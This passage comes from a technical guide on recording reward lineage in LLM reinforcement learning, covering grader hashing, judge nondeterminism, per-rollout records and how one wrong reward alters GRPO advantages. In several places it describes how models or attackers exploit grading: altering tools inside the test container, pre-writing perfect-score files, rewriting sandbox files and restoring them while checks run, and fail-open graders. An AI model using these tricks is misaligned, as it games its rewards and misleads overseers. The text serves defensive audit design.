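The task can also differ from its stored copy. In Osmosis's template mode, the software copies a task folder for each rollout and replaces the instruction with the prompt from the incoming request, so a hash of the original folder would cover an instruction the model never saw. By default, the software can also install extra packages into the copied container image. A team therefore has to hash the copy after these changes, and promptly, because by default the software deletes the working files of successful rollouts once it has archived their outputs.

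A request can fetch its task from a package collection or a Git repository during the run. Osmosis advises developers to pin these sources to a fixed reference or commit. The files on a branch change over time, so a branch name would not identify the exact task.

Grading scripts may download software as well. In an example from Harbor, `test.sh` fetches version 0.1 of a scoring package when grading begins. The command does not specify versions for that package's dependencies, so two rollouts an hour apart could use different ones even though the script's hash is the same. A developer can avoid this by installing everything in advance and hashing the resulting image, or can record the full list of installed packages each time.

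### Judges, websites and generated tasks

The team cannot hash influences on a score that it doesn't control, most commonly a judge model hosted by another company. The example judge in the Osmosis documentation uses the name `gpt-5.2`, without a date. This name is an *alias*, which the provider can point to a newer version of the model at any time.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the same judge setup in May and August under an undated model name. Many verdicts differed, but Yorke could not tell how much of the difference came from ordinary randomness and how much from a possible change of model. For the main experiment in October, Yorke used a dated version of GPT-4.1 instead. Ayyagari called judges by alias but checked the version the service reported, which stayed constant.

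A team that uses a hosted judge should request a dated version where one exists and store the version reported with each reply, along with the complete request and the raw reply. The manifest can include the reported version but should mark it as the provider's claim, because the team can't check the weights. Providers may withdraw even dated versions. The cloud platform in Ayyagari's study withdrew an older Gemini model before he could compare it with its successor. If the judge behind a doubtful reward is no longer available, the stored reply is the only record of its judgment. A team that needs to rerun a judge years later would do better to host an open-weight model and keep a copy of its weights.

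Live websites cause similar trouble. Two of the tasks that Ding and colleagues repeated had tests that fetched a web address. The original runs had network access and the repeated runs did not, so their verdicts differed. The best remedy is to save the web page with the task and have the tests use the saved copy. If a task needs live information, the record should include the response the grader received, or at least its hash and the time of the request.

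The starting number, or *seed*, is not enough to identify a task generated by a program. Seed 1234 might produce a different arithmetic problem after someone edits the generator or updates the library that supplies its random numbers. The task manifest should include the generator's code, libraries, data files, settings, and seed. It should also include the hash of the finished problem and its reference answer, so that an investigator who regenerates the problem can check that it matches the one the model attempted.

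### Resolving identity when the score is computed

A manifest written at the start of a run describes the grader only at that moment. Suppose an attacker changes `test_leap_year.py` at 14:00 so that it also accepts any program containing a certain comment, then restores the original at 15:00. The training configuration names the same file throughout. An engineer who inspects the test file the next morning finds the original tests, and the repository may show no edits. If every reward record contains the hash from the start of the run, the rewards from that hour also appear to come from the original tests.

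A live grader can change briefly without anyone intending harm. An engineer might try a quick fix, notice that it makes things worse, and put the old file back. To record such a change, malicious or not, the grading system has to compute the hashes from the files it uses for each score, or for each batch of scores from one loaded copy.

Those hashes can be wrong if a file changes between the time it is hashed and the time it is loaded. If a program hashes the test file and then opens it again to run it, someone could replace the file in between. It is safer to read the file once, then hash and execute the same bytes, or to run the tests from a read-only copy. A grader that stays in memory for days may keep running old code after someone edits the file on disk, so a fresh hash of the file would not match the code in use. Such a grader needs to compute its hash when it loads the code and attach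 that hash to every score until it restarts.

An attacker who controls the grader can also make it report a false hash. This is harder if a separate program, which the attacker doesn't control, starts the grader and computes the hash from outside. That program can also check each hash against a list of versions that reviewers have approved. If an unfamiliar hash appeared during a run, the program could alert the team within the hour, rather than leaving the change to be found in an investigation weeks later.

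The model can interfere with grading even when the hashes are correct. If it works in the same container where its tests will run, it may alter a tool the tests rely on. The test files would still match their hashes, but the verdict would be false. One defense is to run the tests in a clean container and copy in only the model's permitted changes. The grader should also record any edits it discards, since these are useful evidence of an attempted exploit.

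### Why equal hashes can give different scores

Two scores for the same rollout can differ even if every hash matches. In practice, setting a judge model's temperature to 0 does not remove the randomness, although in principle it should, because the model then always chooses its most probable next token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A judge's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If a tiny difference changes one token, the rest of the reply may change too.

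Thinking Machines sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies took 42 seconds with an improved version of this method and 26 seconds without it. A team that hosts its own judge can decide whether repeatable scores are worth the extra time.

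For a self-hosted judge, the batch size and the number and type of GPUs are also worth recording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing any of these can change a model's replies significantly, especially for models that reason at length. The provider of a hosted judge may not disclose these details.

Judges vary widely in how often they change their verdicts when a judgment is repeated, even at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. Ayyagari repeated every judgment ten times at temperature 0 and found rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge. In Yorke's test, a dated version of GPT-4.1 compared the same pairs of answers again, and the winner changed, or a tie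 appeared or disappeared, on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these were close calls. The result changed on 43.4% of prompts that the judge had first scored as a tie, but on only about 5% of those where it had strongly preferred one answer.

A team that corrects a judge's prompt and rescores old rollouts has to account for ordinary variation. In Yorke's experiment, a new prompt that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes, but repeating the old prompt changed 21.2%, and repeating the new one changed 19.3%. Yorke subtracts the average of these two rates and attributes the remaining 6.7 percentage points to the new instructions. An investigator who counted every difference as a correction would report an effect about four times too large. The subtraction gives only a total and cannot identify which individual rewards changed because of the prompt.

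Tests can also be *flaky*, which *REAP* (2026) defines as giving varying results when the code they check hasn't changed. Its system runs tests several times, with warm-up runs to absorb temporary failures before the run that counts. When Ding and colleagues repeated 1,929 evaluations in three identical runs, only two gave mixed results. Cutting the processing power from four processors to a quarter of one changed the majority verdict for the same two.

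The repeated verdicts differed from the original archived ones more often, in 23 cases (1.19%). Seven followed a revision to the list of required tests, and nine involved the tests that needed a website. Ding and colleagues could not explain the last seven, which disappeared when they used a different machine. When they used rebuilt container images, 16 majority verdicts changed. A hash of the test list or image would have shown the investigator that those parts differed, but it would not have explained the seven cases that depended on the machine.

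A lineage record therefore needs the original score as well as the hashes. Running the same grader again may not reproduce it.

### Using reference rollouts to detect drift

A team can detect some of these hidden changes by rescoring a fixed set of *reference rollouts* at regular intervals. The rollouts never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader or the systems it depends on. If the manifest's hash has also changed, the team can start by checking what changed in the manifest. Otherwise, a hosted judge may have a new version under the same name, or a machine may be behaving differently.

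*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper on training agents to write weather reports, uses a related method. Because scores varied even at temperature 0, each judge scored the same stored reports in three complete passes, and the paper reports the average. Repeating such passes throughout a training run would also reveal gradual changes in the judges' scoring.

The team first has to measure how much a judge's verdicts normally vary. Suppose the judge usually changes its verdict on 5% of 200 reference rollouts, or about ten per check, when it hasn't been updated. If the changes are independent, more than 19 would be unusual. An unannounced update that altered 15% of the verdicts, or about 30, would stand out. Comparing only the average score could miss it. Yorke's accuracy-first prompt, for example, moved the average by just 0.49 points on a 100-point scale.

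The choice of rollouts matters more than their number. The set should include correct and incorrect answers, unusual formats, close calls and known exploits, and it should cover every type of grader in the run. It should also contain several different correct solutions to the same task. Ding and colleagues tested a grading setup that supplied only the software packages needed by the official solution. The setup rejected six of 15 other solutions that the original grader had accepted, because they needed different package versions. The official solution passed on all 11 tasks they had selected, so a check that used only official solutions would have missed the problem.

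Even a varied set will miss rare faults. If a fault affects one rollout in 1,000, a random set of 200 reference rollouts has about an 82% chance of missing it. Ding and colleagues calculate that ruling out an error rate of 3% with 95% confidence takes 99 independent cases with no errors. The fault must also be able to affect those cases. In their study of network restrictions, only 59 of 281 solutions ran under conditions that the restriction changed, so the other 222 provided no evidence about it.

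Reference rollouts should pass through the same servers and software as ordinary rollouts, without a label that would let a tampered grader treat them differently. Their scores must stay out of the training batches. Running them at unpredictable times makes them harder for an attacker to avoid, although an hour-long change could still fall between two runs. Hashes computed with each score would catch that change, and the reference rollouts can catch a provider's update that doesn't change any hash.

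The reference answers are fixed, so they cannot show whether the grader is becoming less accurate on the new kinds of answer the policy learns to produce. To find out, someone has to check a sample of recent rollouts by hand and add the revealing ones to the reference set.

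## What to record for each rollout, and when to record it

Thousands of rollouts can share one grader hash and one task hash. The lineage record links those hashes to a single rollout and traces that rollout's reward into training. The table below shows a complete record, with invented values, for one of the two divisible-by-four programs in the leap-year group. The last column lists what an investigator could not do without each field. The optional fields help with narrower questions, so a team short of storage can drop them first.

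| Field | Example | Status | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and branch | run-07, branch b | Required | Separating rewards behind the final model from those a rollback abandoned |
| Rollout | r-88213 | Required | Tracing a reward to the text that earned it |
| Group | g-11027 | Required | Finding the seven other rollouts whose advantages this reward affected |
| Attempt | 1 | Required | Telling a retry from a duplicate entry |
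| Task hash | 5d20 | Required | Finding every reward from a task with faulty tests |
| Environment hash | 2be7 | Required | Finding every rollout from a misconfigured workspace |
| Policy version | 410 for tokens 1–640, 411 for tokens 641–903 | Required | Dating the first appearance of a behavior |
| Token probabilities | file p-88213 | Optional | Recomputing an update exactly |
| Reason generation stopped | finished | Optional | Separating wrong answers from answers cut off at the length limit |
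| Rollout hash and location | 6d1e, store 3 | Required | Re-grading the rollout, and checking that nobody has altered it |
| Grader hash | a61c | Required | Listing every reward from a faulty grader version |
| Grader input hash and location | b840, store 3 | Required | Checking what the grader received |
| Raw grader output | "3 passed" | Required for judges, otherwise optional | Separating a bad verdict from a parsing error |
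| Component scores | tests 1.0, length penalty 0.0 | Required | Finding which part of the reward was wrong |
| Final reward | 1.0 | Required | Comparing the original reward with a corrected one |
| Grading status | completed | Required | Telling a real score from a default |
| Times | sampled 09:14:10, graded 09:14:52, used 09:18:30 | Required | Finding rewards from a period of trouble that changed no hash |
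| Filter decision | kept in group average, kept in loss | Required | Explaining why a rollout did or did not influence training |
| Batch | b-2290 | Required | Finding what the trainer combined with this reward |
| Optimizer steps | 412 | Required | Listing the affected updates |
| Readable names | leap-year, grader version 2 | Optional | Searching when nobody knows the hash |

Some algorithms leave the group field empty. The one in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), for instance, samples only one rollout per prompt.

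### Policy versions and segments

The policy's weights can change before a long rollout finishes. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a system that pauses such a rollout, installs new weights, and resumes it under the updated policy. If the record held only the starting version, an investigator who found an exploit at token 700 of the example would attribute it to version 410, although version 411 generated it.

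*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) and *SeamlessFlow* (2025) solve this by recording the policy version for every token. Recording the version for each range of tokens, as in the table, keeps the same information in much less space. *JoyNexus* (2026) reads the version once, before the model starts to interact with its environment, which is enough only if the weights stay fixed until the rollout ends.

*Intern-S2-Preview* also stores the probability that the policy gave each token at sampling time. A team can't count on recomputing these probabilities later, because the inference engine and the trainer may compute different values even with the same weights. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces most of the difference in its model to the router, which sends each token to a few of the model's many specialized subnetworks and may pick different ones in the two programs. The probabilities are optional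 in a lineage record because an investigator can list the affected steps without them, although the trainer usually needs them.

When a long-running agent runs out of room in its context window, the software around it replaces part of the history with a summary. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, calls the stretches between these replacements *segments*. All segments of a rollout share one final reward, so one wrong grade can affect the model through several separate pieces of training text. Occamy's software therefore labels every model call with its rollout, turn and segment, and keeps the history from before and after each replacement.

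The same software stores the token IDs that the model read and wrote, because they can't be reliably recovered from a chat log. Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, and a template may reformat earlier messages. The rollout hash should therefore cover the token IDs.

### Component scores

Verma logs the reward's components beside the total so that a reader can see which one the model exploited. The components also let a team correct some rewards without running the tests again. Suppose a rollout passes all its tests and loses 0.2 for length, for a reward of 0.8, and the team later finds that the length penalty counted tool output as the model's writing. If the components were logged, the team only has to recalculate the penalty. The team couldn't tell from the total alone whether the rollout lost 0.2 for length or got partial credit for passing four tests out of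 five.

Some reward components depend on other rollouts. In one stage of its training, *Occamy-1.0* adds an efficiency reward that compares each rollout's number of steps with the average for rollouts in its group that earned the same accuracy reward. Suppose three rollouts pass after 10, 20 and 30 steps. The average is 20, so their efficiency rewards are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the 10-step rollout passed only because of a faulty test, correcting the test raises the average to 25 and changes the other two efficiency rewards to 0.2 and −0.2.

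The faulty test changed the rewards of two rollouts that it had graded correctly. An investigator who re-graded only the 10-step rollout would miss this, so the record should include the formula's inputs, which here are the number of steps and the average.

### When a zero is not a grade

Failures in the systems around the model are common enough to matter. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that roughly 16% of a sample of early rollouts had at least one failure caused by the *sandbox*, the isolated computer in which the model works. Timeouts alone invalidated about 6–7% of all rollouts before the developers fixed a shortage of disk space, and less than 1% afterwards. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports that 5.9% of the task environments in one collection failed their own starting checks, before any model had used them.

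If the software scores such failures as zero, the model learns from them. *iCoder-27B* (2026) reports that this happened in its own training and warns that a broken grading service then looks just like a lasting weakness in the model. In the leap-year group, if the grader crashes on one of the five passing programs and returns 0, the group average falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The program's advantage becomes −0.5 instead of 0.375, so the optimizer step lowers the probability of a program that passes every test.

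*iCoder-27B* adopted retries and a *sentinel*, a number outside the normal reward range that marks a rollout that could not be graded. The trainer excludes marked rollouts from the group average and the loss (the quantity from which it computes the gradient). In a lineage record, a separate status field is safer than a special number such as −99, which someone may later average with the other rewards without knowing what it means. The status field should record what went wrong, and the lineage record should also include any default reward the trainer received.

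*Code-A1* (2026) instead assigns a reward of 0 to a rollout whose tests still get no response after up to five attempts. According to the paper, this failure can't mislead the model because the rollouts in the group all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. That holds when the outage covers the whole group. If the service recovered partway through, the group would mix default zeros with real scores, and only the status field would distinguish them.

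A grader can also fail in the model's favor. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found graders that applied the reference solution before running the tests, so the reward did not depend on the model's work. *BenchShield* (2026) tested several ways of isolating graders from the models they judge, and none fixed *fail-open* handling, in which a check that cannot finish counts as a pass. Isolation doesn't fix this because it only controls access to the grader, and the fault is in how the grader interprets a result. The record should therefore show a pass only when the grader explicitly reported one.

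### The grader's exact input

A grader hash identifies the program that gave the score, but not what that program read. Suppose a judge should see only the final answer, which other software takes from the rollout, inserts into a template and sends to the judge. If a developer changes that software so that it sends the whole transcript, the judge will read the chain of thought, even though its code, prompt and weights haven't changed. The hash may still be a61c, and the version number is still correct. Anthropic traced its accidental training on chains of thought to the software that runs its environments, which is where a fault of this kind would arise.

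Adding the software that fills in the template to the manifest would help an investigator date the change, but the investigator could not tell from a new hash that the judge had begun to read the model's reasoning. To show that, the recorder has to capture the completed input immediately before the grader reads it. It can store the text once under its content hash and put the hash in the record.

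The captured input also helps engineers debug ordinary errors. According to Verma, the reward function in veRL, a training framework, often receives only the model's text and the reference answer. A grader that counts tool calls must then find them in the text. If the count looks wrong, an engineer can repeat the search on the captured input and see whether the text was incomplete or the parser missed a call.

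Storing both the rollout and the grader's input lets a program search each input for passages from that rollout's chain of thought. The search takes little enough compute to run on every input. It would miss a summary of the reasoning and would raise false alarms when the model repeats its reasoning in the answer, so it can't entirely replace a human reader.

### Redwood's two checks

Redwood Research proposes that a person read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code or reward model. If 8% of rollouts are affected, as in Claude Mythos Preview, the chance that none of the 100 is affected is about 0.02%. If 0.01% are affected, the chance of finding even one is about 1%, and a reader would need roughly 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%.

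The person doing the reading also has to know what doesn't belong there. Redwood Research suspects that miscommunication about this may have contributed to Anthropic's errors. It suggests focusing some of the reading on especially influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smaller error in Claude Opus 4.6 was concentrated. Reading a few samples from every environment would also help. These faults tend to cluster in one kind of task, as that error did, and a purely random sample can easily miss a small cluster.

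For the other check, which needs no reader, the team would change only the chain of thought in random rollouts and see whether the reward changes. Judges' scores vary between runs, so the team would also score the unchanged rollouts repeatedly to measure that variation. Redwood Research expects that a program could pick out differences larger than this normal variation.

For this test, the team has to alter the stored rollout and then run all the software that builds the grader's input, because altering only the finished input would bypass the faulty step. The alteration should also be one that would be expected to change the score, such as an added admission of cheating. Minor changes in wording might not affect the score even if they reached the grader.

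The two checks catch different faults. A grader that receives the chain of thought but compares only the final number would pass the alteration test, but someone reading the grader's input would notice the extra text. If a length penalty counted the reasoning by mistake, the alteration test would catch the effect on the reward, but a reader would miss it because the reasoning never appears in the judge's input.

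Redwood Research guesses that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch such environments fairly reliably would take a couple of person-weeks. It calls this speculation because it doesn't know how Anthropic's teams work.

### Five points at which to write

Some teams reconstruct their records after training, with mixed results. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on questions about driving scenes, gives a hash for its training file but says the researchers calculated it during a later audit. The original data identifier was blank. The file is probably the right one, because the number of examples with each label matches the training log, but individual examples could still have changed. *LocusRL* (2026) had a configuration file that specified ten training steps. The file didn't show whether the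 run had completed those steps or which examples they had used, so the paper lists the fields it could not recover as unavailable.

To avoid such gaps, the recorder should write while the rollout moves through training:

1. **Sampled.** The recorder opens the entry before generation begins, with the run, group, task, environment and starting policy version. *JoyNexus* reserves a numbered job at this point. If the machine then dies, the open entry shows that a rollout existed. When generation ends, the recorder adds the rollout hash, the range of tokens from each policy version and the reason for stopping.
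2. **Graded.** *Occamy-1.0* seals the record of the rollout before grading, so that nothing in the grading process can alter the evidence. The recorder then adds the grader hash, input hash, raw output, component scores, status and reward.
3. **Filtered.** The training software decides whether to use the rollout, and the recorder writes down the decision and the reason.
4. **Placed in a batch.** The recorder adds the batch identifier. This is also a good time to check the entry. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) checks the policy version, the order of the model's calls and the hashes of its responses before it assembles a piece of training text.
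5. **Used in a step.** The recorder adds the step number once the optimizer has changed the weights. A scheduled step may never run. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) also records a hash of the weights before and after each step, which ties the entry to an actual change in the model.

Filtering is the easiest of these to neglect, since a discarded rollout seems to have no effect on the model, but training software discards many rollouts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a system that generates about 1.5 times the rollouts it needs and drops every group whose rewards are all equal. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes one that discards groups that have waited too long for the trainer. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes one that can remove a whole group if one of its rollouts came from an old policy.

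A faulty grader can cause the software to discard a group. Another leap-year group might contain six programs that use the full rule and two that check only whether the year divides by four. The three original tests accept all eight, so the rewards are equal and the software drops the group. With the test for 1900, the two faulty programs would have scored 0, and the optimizer step would have made them less likely. The model missed that correction, even though no wrong reward entered an optimizer step. An investigator who had only the records of trained rollouts would never find the group.

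Discarded rollouts also belong in the total when a team reports what share of its rollouts a fault affected. And they may contain the first examples of an exploit, from before it earned enough reward to spread.

The word "filtered" is too vague for this field. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a rollout that hits the length or turn limit without a valid answer still counts when calculating its group's advantages but contributes nothing to the loss. Its reward therefore still affects how the model learns from the other rollouts. *ClawGym II* (2026) leaves rollouts with explicit sandbox failures out of both calculations. The record needs to show separately whether a rollout was included in the group average and whether it was included in the loss, as in the example.

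### Retries and corrected scores

When a model fails a task and tries again, the second attempt needs its own entry. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains programming agents on such chains of attempts. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, their rewards are 0 and 1. Giving both a 1 because the chain ended well would reward the failed program. If the first attempt succeeds, there is no second, and the paper marks the missing attempt with a special symbol because a 0 would mean the model had tried and failed.

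A grader may also run more than once on the same rollout, perhaps because its first run timed out. The rollout identifier then stays the same, but each grading attempt gets its own number, status and raw output. Otherwise a flaky test that fails twice and passes on the third try would look like one that passed immediately.

Corrections follow the same rule. If the team adds the test for 1900 and re-grades rollout r-88213, the recorder appends an entry with the new task hash c8e6, the corrected reward of 0, the date, the reason, and a reference to the original entry. The original reward of 1 stays in the record because the optimizer used it at step 412.

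If someone replaced the 1 with a 0, the stored rewards would no longer match the advantages used in step 412. A search for changed rewards compares old values with new ones, so it would miss the reward the team had corrected because the old value would be gone. The corrected grader might also be wrong. If the team revises it again, appended entries preserve all three scores and the grader version that produced each.

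### Crashes, duplicates and late writes

Large training runs are *asynchronous*, meaning some machines generate rollouts while others update the weights, and neither group waits for the other. As a result, events can reach the recorder late, twice, out of order or not at all.

*Laminar* (2025) points out that when a machine fails, existing systems lose every unfinished rollout on it, and one rollout can take hours to generate. The entries opened at the start of sampling show which rollouts were lost. If most of them came from one environment with very long tasks, the surviving rollouts would misrepresent that environment, and nobody would know without the open entries.

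A crash can also undo completed training. According to *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025), the failure of one critical worker in current systems restarts the whole job and discards progress. Step numbers then repeat, as they do after a deliberate rollback, but the software may restart by itself when no engineer is present to note it. Every restart should therefore open a new branch automatically. The records also need to be stored outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint could erase the entries for the abandoned steps.

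Duplicates usually occur when a worker sends an entry, loses the connection before it receives confirmation, and sends the entry again. If each event has a fixed identifier, the recorder can recognize the second copy and ignore it. *Occamy-1.0* uses stable identifiers so that a repeated network request doesn't repeat an action. But two optimizer steps that use the same rollout are separate events, so the recorder must keep both. *AsyncFlow* (2025) already keeps a consumption record for each sample to stop two groups of workers from training on it within the same task.

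A score can arrive too late for the trainer to use it. *Code-A1* stops a test after ten seconds. Suppose a grader with that limit runs over, the trainer receives a default of 0, and the real score of 1 arrives two seconds later. The record must keep 0 as the reward that the trainer used and append 1 as a late score. If the recorder kept only the latest value, it would report a reward that the trainer never used.

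Arrival times don't reliably show the order of events, because machines' clocks differ and a rollout may wait in a queue through several updates. The entries should refer to one another by identifier, so that a "used in step" entry still links to its grade if the grade arrives later. The records for a step are complete only when every rollout in its batch has all its entries.

A stricter policy is to keep a rollout out of training until its record is complete. *Occamy-1.0* admits a rollout only if its software can link the model's tokens, the changes in the environment and the grade. Rollouts that fail this test stay available for audit but do not train the model. However, a broken recorder can then halt an expensive run. A team that won't accept this could let workers save entries on their own disks during an outage, as long as it records the outage as a gap.

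### Who should write the record

A model that can change its own record can hide an exploit. The agents in *Avalon-M1* (2026) control their sandbox almost completely. They can rewrite the system's tools, the files that a grader will judge, and even the program that runs the platform's commands. A checking program inside the sandbox would not help, because an agent could restore clean files while the program ran and change them again afterwards. The designers therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox and log every tool call from outside it. A server, also outside, compares the files with a list it made during setup. It can detect a replaced file because it relies on a timestamp that the agents have no permission to reset.

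Scores need the same protection. Graders often write the score to a file, which other software then reads. If the model can write to that location, it can leave a perfect score there in advance. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of programming agents, takes the grade directly from the grader's output and flags any reward file that existed beforehand. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) keeps its official grader outside the agent's workspace and stores each log with the task, container image and parser version, so a reader can trace a reported score to its run.

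A developer who writes a grader and also controls its log could deliberately relabel an embarrassing batch of scores, or accidentally spoil old entries by "fixing" them after repairing a bug. The grader should therefore only return its result, and a separate recorder controlled by another team should compute the hashes, add the time and write the entry. The recorder should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them.

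Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who can edit it. One safeguard is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controlled the entire log could recalculate every hash, so the team should regularly give the latest hash to another party, who can later check that the log still produces it.

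A hash chain cannot show that an entry was never written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a chained log for agents that protects the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. Zhao's remedy is to compare the log with a second record that the agent does not write. A training team already has suitable records, because the inference engine can count the rollouts it generated and the trainer can count those it used. Suppose the engine reports 10,240 rollouts for one morning, but the lineage records contain only 10,200 grades and 36 explained failures. Four rollouts are missing, and if the engine also kept their identifiers, an engineer can find out which tasks they came from and which grader should have scored them.

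## How to trace a reward into gradient updates

A lineage record identifies the optimizer step that used a reward, but an error in that reward usually affects other rollouts too. To find every affected step, an investigator has to trace the calculation from the reward to the advantages, and from there to the gradient.

### One wrong reward, eight changed advantages

The leap-year example measured an advantage as the distance between a rollout's reward and the group's average. The usual GRPO formula also divides that distance by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

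A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, credits the formula to the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, in which Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so a wrong reward affects the correct parts of an answer as much as the faulty ones.

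Suppose two of eight rollouts solve a harder task. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. If a bad grader also accepts one of the six failures, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

| Rollouts | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward from the bad grader | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that solve the task | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.29 |
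| One failure that the grader accepts | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Five other failures | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |

The optimizer step now makes the accepted failure more likely instead of less likely. It also gives the two correct rollouts about a quarter less weight than it should, and pushes the other five failures down about a third too hard. The one wrong reward altered the advantages of all eight rollouts, so a search for wrong rewards finds only one of the eight affected rollouts.

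Abdulsalam and colleagues derive a shortcut for groups whose rewards are all 0 or 1. If n of the G rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has −√(n/(G − n)). They add up the advantages of the rollouts that share a feature to estimate whether training will strengthen it. Suppose the accepted failure and one of the five others skip the same input check. With correct grades, their advantages add up to −1.15, so training discourages skipping the check. With the bad grade, they add up to +0.52, so training encourages it, even though the grader rejected one of the two programs. The sum is a rough guide because it ignores differences in length and the trainer's limits on each update.

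A wrong reward can also make a group influence training when it should have had no influence. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero. (The model may still change slightly, because many versions of GRPO penalize drift from an earlier model regardless of the rewards.) If the grader wrongly accepts one of the eight, that rollout has an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight when rewards are 0 or 1, and the other seven have −0.38 each.

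Dividing by the standard deviation makes the error worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the division raises advantages on questions where the rewards vary little. Here, it increases the rise in the wrongly accepted rollout's advantage from 0.875 in both groups to 1.87 in the first and 2.65 in the second. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, each error can therefore do more damage on tasks the model can't yet solve.

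Training programs differ in how they calculate the standard deviation, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage depends on this choice. A program that divides by seven instead of eight when it averages the squared differences would give the two correct rollouts an advantage of +1.62 instead of +1.73. Programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. The recorder should store the advantage the trainer used, along with the mean, standard deviation and constant, because recomputing the advantage later from a textbook formula may give a slightly different number.

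### How an error spreads beyond its group

Some trainers subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a batch of 64 groups like the one above, each with two correct rollouts out of eight, one false success then shrinks every advantage in the other 63 groups by about 0.2%, for example from 1.732 to 1.729. If every changed value counts, the error has altered all 512 advantages in the batch. An investigator should keep these tiny changes separate from the large ones in the faulty group, or the list of altered advantages will do little to show where the damage is.

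A false reward affects more updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO developed. PPO doesn't need groups because it uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward the policy will get, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. False rewards train the critic to predict too much reward. If its prediction for a kind of task rises from 0.25 to 0.40, a later correct solution will have an advantage of 0.60 instead of 0.75, even if a sound grader scored it. The recorder can store each prediction and the version of the critic that made it. But the critic has learned from all its earlier rewards, so nobody can tell from these entries how much of a prediction came from the false ones.

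A false reward can also change which groups the trainer uses. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains a model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. Verma credits DAPO with this method, called *dynamic sampling*. The trainer would normally drop a group of eight failures, but it keeps the group if the grader wrongly marks one of them correct. If the trainer collects groups until the batch is full, the extra group displaces a correctly graded one, which may never be used to train the model. The displaced group's records contain no wrong reward, so an investigator can connect it to the fault only through the filter decisions for that batch.

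The extra group also reduces the influence of every other group in the update. The loss that Abdulsalam and colleagues use averages the contributions of all the tokens, so if the false success adds 8,000 tokens to a batch that would otherwise have had 400,000, each of the other tokens counts about 2% less. Many trainers also cap the size of the gradient. When a large false advantage pushes the gradient over the cap, the trainer scales down the entire gradient, including the parts from sound rollouts. Storing the token count and the gradient's size before scaling at each step is enough to detect both effects.

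An *adaptive curriculum* carries a grading error into later batches because it chooses tasks by how often the model has recently solved them. Suppose it selects tasks with success rates between 10% and 90%. An unsolvable task has a 0% success rate, so it stays out of training. One false success in eight attempts raises that rate to 12.5%, and the curriculum may then select the task many times. False successes can also push a task above 90%, and the curriculum will then retire it before the model has learned it. A retired task produces no more rollouts, so there are no further rewards to trace. To find such cases, the team needs a log of each task's success rate and of each decision to select or retire it.

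A false reward may lead the curriculum to choose a later batch whose grades are all correct. That batch's update doesn't count as affected, because none of its advantages changed. An investigator can list the batch separately as one whose contents the fault influenced.

### Linking rollouts to optimizer steps

Trainers usually divide a batch into *minibatches* and take one optimizer step for each. They may go through the batch more than once, and each pass is called an *epoch*. With 512 rollouts, minibatches of 128 and two epochs, one batch produces eight optimizer steps and uses every rollout twice.

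The rollout's record can list the step numbers, but other details differ between its two uses, so it helps to keep a separate link table with one row for each use of a rollout in a step. The table below uses invented values to show both uses of the wrongly accepted rollout from the worked example, with rows displayed as columns for easier reading. The batch produced steps 421 to 428, and the team saves a checkpoint every 20 steps.

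| Field | First use | Second use | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout and group | r-90541, g-11318 | r-90541, g-11318 | Find the seven other rollouts whose advantages changed |
| Optimizer step | 423 | 425 | List the affected updates |
| Epoch and minibatch | 1, minibatch 3 | 2, minibatch 1 | Tell planned reuse from a duplicate entry |
| Microbatch and position | 2, position 5 | 7, position 1 | Repeat the calculation in the same order |
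| Reward entry | grading attempt 1 | grading attempt 1 | See which score the trainer read if the grader ran twice |
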